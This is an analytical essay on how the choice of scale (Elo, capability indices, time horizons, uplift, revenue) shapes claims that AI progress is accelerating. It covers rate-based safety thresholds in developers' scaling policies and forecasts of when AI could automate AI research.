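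The most serious objection is that measuring revenue growth across years requires a price index that adjusts for quality, because a dollar buys far more AI each year. If the price of a fixed level of capability falls tenfold in a year while revenue triples, customers are buying 30 times as much AI. But to know that the level was fixed, statisticians need a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon. Without one, they can measure how fast spending on AI is growing but not how fast customers are getting more for their money.

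## How the choice of scale decides what counts as acceleration

Even if researchers agreed on what to measure, the shape of progress would depend on the scale they used. The same chess engines improve steadily in Elo points, exponentially in playing strength, and ever more slowly in the share of games they win against a fixed opponent. AI companies have written phrases such as "double the rate of progress" into their safety policies, so the choice of scale affects when those policies apply.

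### One chess engine on four scales

As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo. Some papers contrast this with faster progress in other fields. But Elo is a logarithmic scale for Bradley–Terry strength, so the same record shows exponential growth in strength. The table shows an invented engine that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 120 Elo points a year, which almost exactly doubles its strength each year. The table assumes no draws.

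| Year | Elo lead | Strength relative to the opponent | Games won | Games per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 240 | 4 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 480 | 16 | 94.1% | 17 |
| 6 | 720 | 64 | 98.5% | 65 |
| 8 | 960 | 256 | 99.6% | 257 |

Progress is linear in Elo, exponential in strength and games per loss, and seems to stall in games won, though all of the columns are correct.

"Accelerating" is ambiguous too. The engine's strength grows 100% a year, so it gains more each year than the year before. That is acceleration if we measure yearly gains, but a constant pace if we measure percentage growth.

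Progress can slow down on one scale while it speeds up on another. If the engine gains 120, 100, 80 and 60 Elo points in four successive years, its strength rises from 1 to 2, 3.5, 5.6 and 7.9. Its yearly gains in strength are 1.0, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.3, so they grow each year while the Elo gains shrink.

Some claims remain true when the scale changes. If a rival reaches the engine's 2024 level in 2026, it is two years behind on every scale that ranks the engines in the same order. Ord identifies another such claim, that if a quantity grows to infinity by a fixed date, so does its logarithm. A claim of faster-than-exponential growth may not remain true, because the quantity's logarithm may grow much more slowly.

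Ord's rule fails when one of the two scales has an upper limit. If the average time between a system's failures goes to infinity on some date, its success rate merely reaches 100% then. METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task METR uses. The system could still lack skills that those tasks don't test, such as learning from very few examples.

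### The argument that no scale measures the speed of progress

Sceptics go further and argue that nobody can currently say how fast AI capability is improving. Their argument has three premises.

Claims about speed need an interval scale, which has equal units throughout. Saying that progress sped up between the second and third of three models requires comparing the gap between them with the gap between the first and second. A scale that gives only the models' order can rank them but can't show which gap is larger.

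The second premise is that fitted scales such as ECI get their intervals from an assumed curve. Because Epoch assumes a logistic curve, a rise from 20% to 50% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 50% to 80%, or from 80% to 94%. Ho and colleagues' straight line fitted the scores about equally well but gives different intervals. Epoch's method also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. If each curve could have its own shape, the scores would establish only the order of the AI models.

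That assumption matters because benchmarks change along with the models. Suppose AI progress slowed while designers wrote new benchmarks that each covered a narrower range of ability. Scores on each new benchmark would still climb from 20% to 80% as quickly as before. Epoch's method can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress only by relying on the shared curve.

The third premise is that test scores rank systems by capability but don't measure how much more capable one system is than another. Typing speed has equal units and a true zero, and faster typists probably make better secretaries on average, but a secretary who types twice as fast is not twice as good. Similarly, a perfect interval scale for answering mathematics questions would not be an interval scale for mathematical ability. Chess comes closest to avoiding this problem, because being good at chess is nearly the same as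 winning. But even in chess, few people would call the best engines infinitely better than human players, although the engines never lose to them.

If all three premises hold, a bend in an index shows that scores improved faster under the index's assumptions, but not whether capability did.

The choice of scale also matters for time horizons, even though they have a true zero and need no anchor models. METR's corrected figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. If every minute represents the same amount of capability, the 426-minute step between them is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

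This example relies on METR's highest estimate for Opus 4.6. On the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as all the earlier growth combined. However, when a quantity more than doubles in one step, that step adds more than all the earlier growth combined, so another model would soon produce the same result.

One explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A problem slightly beyond someone's ability can take them many times longer than one slightly within it. Steady gains in AI ability would then appear as exponential gains in minutes because of how long people take, not because of how AI improves. Nguyen and Fithian found that ability estimates rise in nearly a straight line, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because those estimates also assume a logistic curve.

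### Replies to the argument

One reply is that working time matters in its own right. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do a two-day task replaces twice as much work as one that can do a one-day task. On this view, the step to Opus 4.6 was larger than everything before it in the unit employers care about. This seems absurd only because people judge ability roughly as they judge loudness, where each doubling feels like the same size of step.

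This defends the unit by changing what it measures, from capability to the amount of work replaced. The new claim is easier to test, but the evidence so far is against it, since uplift in METR's trials rose far more slowly than time horizons did.

A second reply is that people can often rank gaps without measuring them. Most people who have used the models would agree that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If a later gap is larger than an earlier one and took no longer to cross, progress sped up on every scale consistent with the ranking. The ranking alone can't show that progress was 1.9 times as fast. In principle, a very large set of such rankings would determine the scale almost completely, but people tend to disagree about gaps of similar size, and those are the comparisons that matter for detecting a change of pace.

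The table shows how much structure each kind of claim needs.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| One model is better than another | Order |
| A developer reached a rival's level 18 months later | Order and dates |
| Progress was faster this year than last year | Gaps that can be ranked |
| Progress was 1.9 times as fast | An interval scale |
| One model is twice as capable as another | A ratio scale |

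A third reply is that AI research might eventually find a scale that doesn't depend on the choice of measure, as physics did for temperature. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, and physicists later developed a theory that gave them a scale independent of either liquid. AI research has further to go because its measures disagree more, with one rising in a straight line and another exponentially.

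The sceptics' argument therefore seems right about unqualified claims that AI capability is accelerating by some factor. It is much weaker against claims of acceleration measured in a unit that someone has a reason to care about, such as hours of work or the odds of a successful attack.

### Whether small developers catch up

The choice of scale also affects whether smaller AI developers are closing the gap with the largest. Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and shared advances in algorithms, but only the larger one also spends more each year. If *P* is the performance measure and *C* the compute they both start with, the gap after *t* years is

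P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC), with b > a > 1

If *P* has an upper limit, the gap always shrinks to zero, because both developers approach the same limit. If *P* has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap shrinks to zero if *P* grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and stays open otherwise. An index that rises in line with log compute and a horizon that rises as a power of compute both grow much faster than that, so the gap stays open on both.

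In the next table, chips and algorithms quadruple everyone's effective compute each year, and the large developer also quadruples its spending. The time horizon is the square root of effective compute (a power of 0.5, close to the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated), and the slope of the success curve is 1.

| Year | Small developer's horizon | Large developer's horizon | Gap in success on a one-hour task | Gap in doublings of the horizon |
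|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 points | 0 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 13 points | 1 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 14 points | 2 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 256 hours | 5.5 points | 4 |
| 6 | 64 hours | 4,096 hours | 1.5 points | 6 |

Looking at the same models, a buyer who needs one-hour tasks done would see the developers converge after the second year, while one who wants the longest possible projects done would see the large developer pull away.

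The gap in time, however, grows on every scale, even while the gap in success rates closes. The small developer reaches the large one's year-2 level in year 4 and year-4 level in year 8.

The theorem describes the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues stress that a gap can widen for a long time before it closes. The theorem also doesn't cover contests in which only rank matters, such as a contract that goes to the best model, because the large developer is always slightly ahead.

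The distinction affects policy on chip exports. If a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, small developers will eventually reach that level, and export restrictions only delay them. If what matters is an advantage with no upper limit, the restrictions can preserve a lead.

### Safety thresholds defined by a rate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In the version that took effect in July 2026, this acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That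 rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help, and it must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as one year bringing as much progress as two years at the baseline. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean growth of about 81-fold. (Growth of 18-fold would double the multiplier, but on a log scale it is only 1.3 times the baseline rate.)

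An 81-fold year doubles the slope of a capability index only under a specific condition. If the index is a function *f* of the logarithm of effective compute, *x*, and a baseline year adds *s* to *x*, then an 81-fold year adds 2*s*. For the index to show twice the progress,

f(x + 2s) − f(x) = 2[f(x + s) − f(x)]

which simplifies to

f(x + 2s) − f(x + s) = f(x + s) − f(x)

The second ninefold increase must therefore add as many points as the first. For this to hold at every level and baseline rate, *f* must be a straight line, meaning that the index is linear in log compute. The table compares such an index with two measures that aren't. The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' exponent.

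| Measure | Gain in a 9-fold year | Gain in an 81-fold year | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index linear in log compute | 10 points | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Index on which the second ninefold increase adds less | 10 points | 18 points | 1.8 |
| Time horizon in minutes, starting at one hour | 103 minutes | 381 minutes | 3.7 |

On the second measure, a company whose effective compute grew 81-fold would narrowly miss the threshold, but on the third it could meet the threshold without any speed-up. If effective compute grew at its usual ninefold a year for two years, the horizon would grow by 103 minutes in the first year and 278 minutes in the second, so the second year would look 2.7 times as fast.

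The linear relation is hard to check independently. When researchers infer algorithmic progress from the index itself, the relation holds by definition. The two versions of the threshold then always agree, and the compute figure adds no evidence.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. But whether progress is constant depends on the scale. A time horizon with a fixed doubling time grows at a constant rate on a log scale but accelerates when measured in minutes.

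OpenAI's threshold requires a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum of five times the trend rate for at least three months. According to the paper, this puts a developer as far ahead of trend as a year at Anthropic's doubled rate. Three months at five times the trend rate bring 15 months of progress, and 12 months at twice the trend rate bring 24, so both leave the developer 12 months ahead.

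To test the proposal, Anterola and colleagues read scores off a chart of Anthropic's version of ECI. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but well short of five times.

On METR's horizons, the speedup for the same pair is much larger in minutes than in doublings. Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, so it gained at least 667 minutes on Opus 4.5 in those 134 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's whole horizon was about an hour, so the baseline is at most about an hour a year. In minutes, progress was therefore at least 30 times as fast as the baseline. In doublings, it was at least one every 78 days, which is at least 1.1 times as fast as METR's published rate of one every 89 days and at least 1.7 times as fast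 as its published rate of one every 131 days.

Anterola and colleagues avoid the figure of 30 by taking the logarithm of any score that grows exponentially. In effect, they choose the scale on which past progress was a straight line and define acceleration as a departure from that line. This is a sensible convention, and it determines the scale for every level that models have already reached. But a record-setting model scores above all those levels, so the size of the gap depends on the assumed curve.

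### How Anthropic measures acceleration

Anthropic fits two straight lines, joined at an earlier model, to its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) over time. That index covers about 300 models, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic then divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one, and a ratio above 1 means that progress sped up after the joining point.

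Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced this measure in April, and the result was an upward bend. With the join at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times. Anterola and colleagues' chart readings for the same two models give 3.3 times. With only 61 days between the releases, an error of three points in the gap changes that ratio by more than 1. Benchmarks matter as well as scale, since outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's public index, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

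Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience, which suggested that the model was far from able to replace researchers.

Later conclusions were similar. At the start of September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to speed up internal research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and described external testing as consistent with this. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both dated 9 November on its *Announcements* page.

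The September conclusion depends heavily on the words "sustained" and "attributable to AI". The threshold lies in the middle of METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. Anthropic privately shared some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the company's February risk report.

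The other way to meet the threshold does not depend on the choice of scale. Whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers at a cost within a factor of five depends on particular jobs and prices, so the answer is the same whether capability is plotted in points, minutes or doublings.

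## How the choice of unit moves forecast dates for automated AI research

The date on which AI could replace a company's researchers doesn't depend on how anyone plots capability, but forecasts of that date do. Forecasters pick a unit, measure its growth, and work out when it will reach a level that they equate with automation. If the unit grows exponentially, the time remaining is

time = doubling time × log₂(required level / present level)

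Many of the best-documented forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

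### A rate and a required level

Every unit's growth rate is uncertain, often by a factor of two or more. The units differ more in how well anyone knows what level automated AI research requires.

Nothing in the ECI scale shows whether an AI that could replace an engineer would score 180 or 220. Effective compute has a similar problem, so forecasters have long based the threshold on the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the resulting forecasts. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and predicted human-level AI in 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain, and its median forecast was 2050.

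Time horizons are easier to interpret, but a large software project might need an AI that can handle a month or several years of work unaided. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon is clearly the right one. Uplift is the easiest to tie to the milestone because it measures how much AI contributes to the work being automated.

### From 12 hours to a working year

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. The table projects forward from that point at each of METR's three doubling times, and shows how a different requirement or trend shape would change the forecast dates. The row for 80% success starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

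| Requirement | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Three working years | April 2028 | April 2029 | November 2030 |
| One working year at 80% success | September 2028 | December 2029 | November 2031 |
| One working year, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | June 2027 | January 2028 | December 2028 |
| Three working years, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 |

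Tripling the required task length delays the forecast date by 5 to 10 months, because it adds only 1.6 doublings. Requiring 80% reliability delays it by 10 to 22 months, and assuming the slowest growth rate instead of the fastest delays it by more than two years. An error in the growth rate therefore matters more than a moderate error in the required length, because any error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left.

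The last two rows assume that doublings speed up. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite, and a trend that bends upwards makes more sense than a straight exponential. In the project's model, later doublings can need less extra effective compute than earlier ones. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The gap between the forecast dates for a one-year and a three-year requirement shrinks from seven months to three.

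This assumption strongly affects the forecast, but the data barely constrain it, because a 10% change from one doubling to the next is far smaller than the error in METR's longest horizon estimates. In the December 2025 version of the model, changing this setting could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Growth in compute and research staff could also slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and money, which would have the opposite effect by making each doubling take longer.

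The straight exponential has held up since February. At 131 days per doubling, 12 hours then would have grown to 36 hours by early September, when GPT-6 Astra was released. That is close to the working week The Information reported for that model.

Horizons measured on real work give much later dates. Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks in October 2026, which is 12.9 doublings short of a working year. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in May 2031. OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply 19 months per doubling for the 80% horizon, which would move the date to 2047, although two dates are weak evidence for a rate. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the forecasters, who require a whole year on benchmark tasks partly because benchmarks are cleaner than real projects. Someone measuring real projects could reasonably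 require a shorter horizon.

### Extrapolating uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with the time horizon, so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they added two other ways of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. The one they trust most extrapolates coding uplift, assuming that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. In the full model, the required uplift is 32, which adds only 0.7 doublings, or three and a half months.

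The present uplift is much harder to pin down. The table keeps the target at 20 and starts the clock in mid-August 2026.

| Present uplift | Source | Gain doubles every 2 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | New recruits in METR's second trial | February 2028 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | Returning developers in the same trial | September 2027 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
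| 1.7 | A private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | June 2027 | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | January 2027 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The dates span more than three years, about as much as in the first three rows of the time-horizon table. Uplift has a clearer target, but the uncertainty is now in the starting value. When AI helps only a little, small errors in the measured gain shift the date a lot, because a gain of 0.04 is more than two doublings behind a gain of 0.2. The formula gives no date for METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, because a negative gain can never reach 19 by doubling.

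The top row is probably too pessimistic. METR thought its own figures were too low, and those figures are for tools that were already old by August. Kokotajlo used 1.04 as a lower bound.

The doubling times are no more certain. The two-month estimate comes from Anthropic's staff surveys. The first survey's figure was a median among people picked for being heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the second's was a geometric mean, so the two may not describe the same kind of person. AI Futures Project forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of the long-run trend on Anthropic's version of ECI. Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for colleagues' impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

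A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that no multiplier on human work shows what happens without humans, because any number times zero is zero. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding effort instantly and people do the remaining 5%. Uplift is 20, yet a company that dismissed its engineers would leave 5% of the work undone and might ship nothing. The full model assumes that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability, because the share of tasks it can do follows an S-curve whose upper limit is above 100%. The authors chose that limit because they find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. That is plausible, but today's uplift reflects the tasks AI already does, so it can't be used to predict how long the last few will take.

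### The revenue anchor and the combined forecast

The other new method uses revenue. The project extends its curve relating the leading developer's revenue to ECI, and guesses what that revenue will be when the Automated Coder first arrives. Using ECI rather than time lets the forecast account for, say, a slowdown in data-centre construction, which would slow the growth of ECI and therefore of revenue.

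In the fit to past data, revenue grows tenfold for every 15 index points. At the model's current pace of 15 points a year, that would mean tenfold growth a year. To account for an expected slowdown, the forecast instead uses five- to sevenfold growth a year, or tenfold for every 18 to 21 points.

Nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to automated coding. If Anthropic's reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026 grew sixfold a year, it would reach $300 billion in June 2027, $1 trillion in February 2028 and $10 trillion in May 2029. Each tenfold increase in the required revenue moves the date back by about 15 months. In December 2025 the project had mentioned a cruder version, which extends revenue until it rivals world economic output. In that version, revenue starts at $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

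Each author assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines the methods' probability distributions as a weighted mixture. In a hypothetical case where uplift has a weight of one half and gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder before 2029, while the other two methods have a weight of one quarter each and give 40% and 50%, the combined chance is 52.5%. Uplift gets the most weight because its required level is clearest and because its growth seems closer to exponential in the logarithm of effective compute. One advantage of time horizons, according to the authors, is that they are easier to measure.

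### How independent the three methods are

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head. The agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

The methods have a lot in common, though. In the full model, each one only sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and the same projection of effective compute turns that into a date. If compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates move later. Switching to ECI doesn't remove this dependence, because the model defines ECI, currently 161 points and rising by 15 a year, as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Even the simple uplift calculation, which avoids effective compute, takes one of its candidate doubling times from a correction based on ECI.

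The same few people also chose the parameters, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Such a bias could have moved the dates by years, since defensible inputs put the time-horizon date anywhere from 2027 to 2031 and the uplift date from 2027 to 2030. Much of the evidence on uplift and revenue comes from one company, Anthropic, which has had an exceptional year.

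Averaging the three methods helps less if they share errors. Suppose each method has a typical error of 18 months. The average would have a typical error of about 10 months if the errors were independent, but 16 months if they had a correlation of 0.7. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another, but it adds little evidence that any of them is right. A stronger test would have different people set the required levels without seeing the resulting dates.

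### How the forecasts have moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. That was the team's most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model moved the project's dates for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of that change came from a different treatment of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence. Lifland's overall median for full coding automation was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2085.

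Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and his required 80% horizon from three years to one. If the horizon grows from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes with a constant doubling time, those two changes bring the date forward by 25 months, and the faster doubling accounts for about three-quarters of that. This calculation still gives September 2029, more than a year after his median, so the difference must come from accelerating doublings and help from AI itself.

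The August forecasts were slightly earlier still, and were more clearly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Until then the authors had not agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so the older dates are not strictly comparable.

The project also checks reality against its own scenario. If AI progress since April 2025 has run at a constant fraction of the pace in *AI 2027*, where coding automation arrives about 21 months after publication, then

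arrival = April 2025 + 21 months / pace

If AI progresses at 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027; at 60%, it arrives in early 2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at roughly 65% in February. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the median across individual predictions was 84%. The formula that converts pace to date gives spring 2028 for 58% and spring 2027 for 84%, so the method of averaging alone moves the date by a year. In August the project's range was 70% to 90%. Uplift was well behind the other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

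In November the comparison reversed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They started from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Every author now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

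This change came from a steeper slope on ECI, measured partly with Anthropic's unreleased models, and not from a new time horizon or revenue figure. METR's range for the speed-up is wide. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

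### Whether AI research can bend its own trend

The earliest dates depend on feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong this loop must be to keep accelerating progress with no growth in compute or staff. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1;
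- the index points that come with more efficient algorithms, about 6.5 for every 2.7-fold gain;
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes with one more index point.

Each additional index point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for AI to replace the growth in research effort that now comes from hiring and buying chips. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year add about seven points, and those seven points alone would have to triple research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

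Staff surveys suggest that each index point raises research effort by about 9%, though the survey figure behind this estimate is probably too high. At 9% a point, seven points would less than double research effort. The threshold could be higher or lower. If research effort has recently grown fivefold a year, the estimate rises to about 22% a point. Such growth is possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Assuming 8.5-fold algorithmic progress and 9 index points per tenfold increase in compute, as comparisons within model families suggest, the estimate is 13%.

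Kokotajlo's uplift figures also fall short. If the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months and the index rises 15 points a year, coding productivity rises by about 6% per index point at an uplift of 2, about 9% at an uplift of 4, and never more than 12%. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, the increase could reach about 17% per point, but only at very high uplift. Research as a whole gains less than coding does, because coding is only part of the work.

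A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. In the same equations, a loop at 60% of the required strength eventually multiplies the growth from extra staff and compute by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that would die out if the company stopped adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

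They argue that the loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, such as optimising code against a clear score. Those skills could accelerate while broader ones, which depend on scarce data, did not. An index full of checkable coding and mathematics problems would then rise explosively, while revenue from other kinds of work might barely change. Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. If one component of training already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and progress then depends on the components that AI helps with least.

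Tadepalli reaches a less settled answer by separating two things that an index combines. One is the share of research tasks that AI can do, whose growth he estimates from METR's time horizons. The other is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it has already taken over, which he estimates from algorithmic progress on fixed tests. Both need a return above 1 for progress to accelerate on its own. If AI can't do enough of the tasks, human work becomes the bottleneck. A fixed stock of chips also limits progress if AI uses it inefficiently. He estimates the first return at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the second at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

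Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Progress becomes self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.
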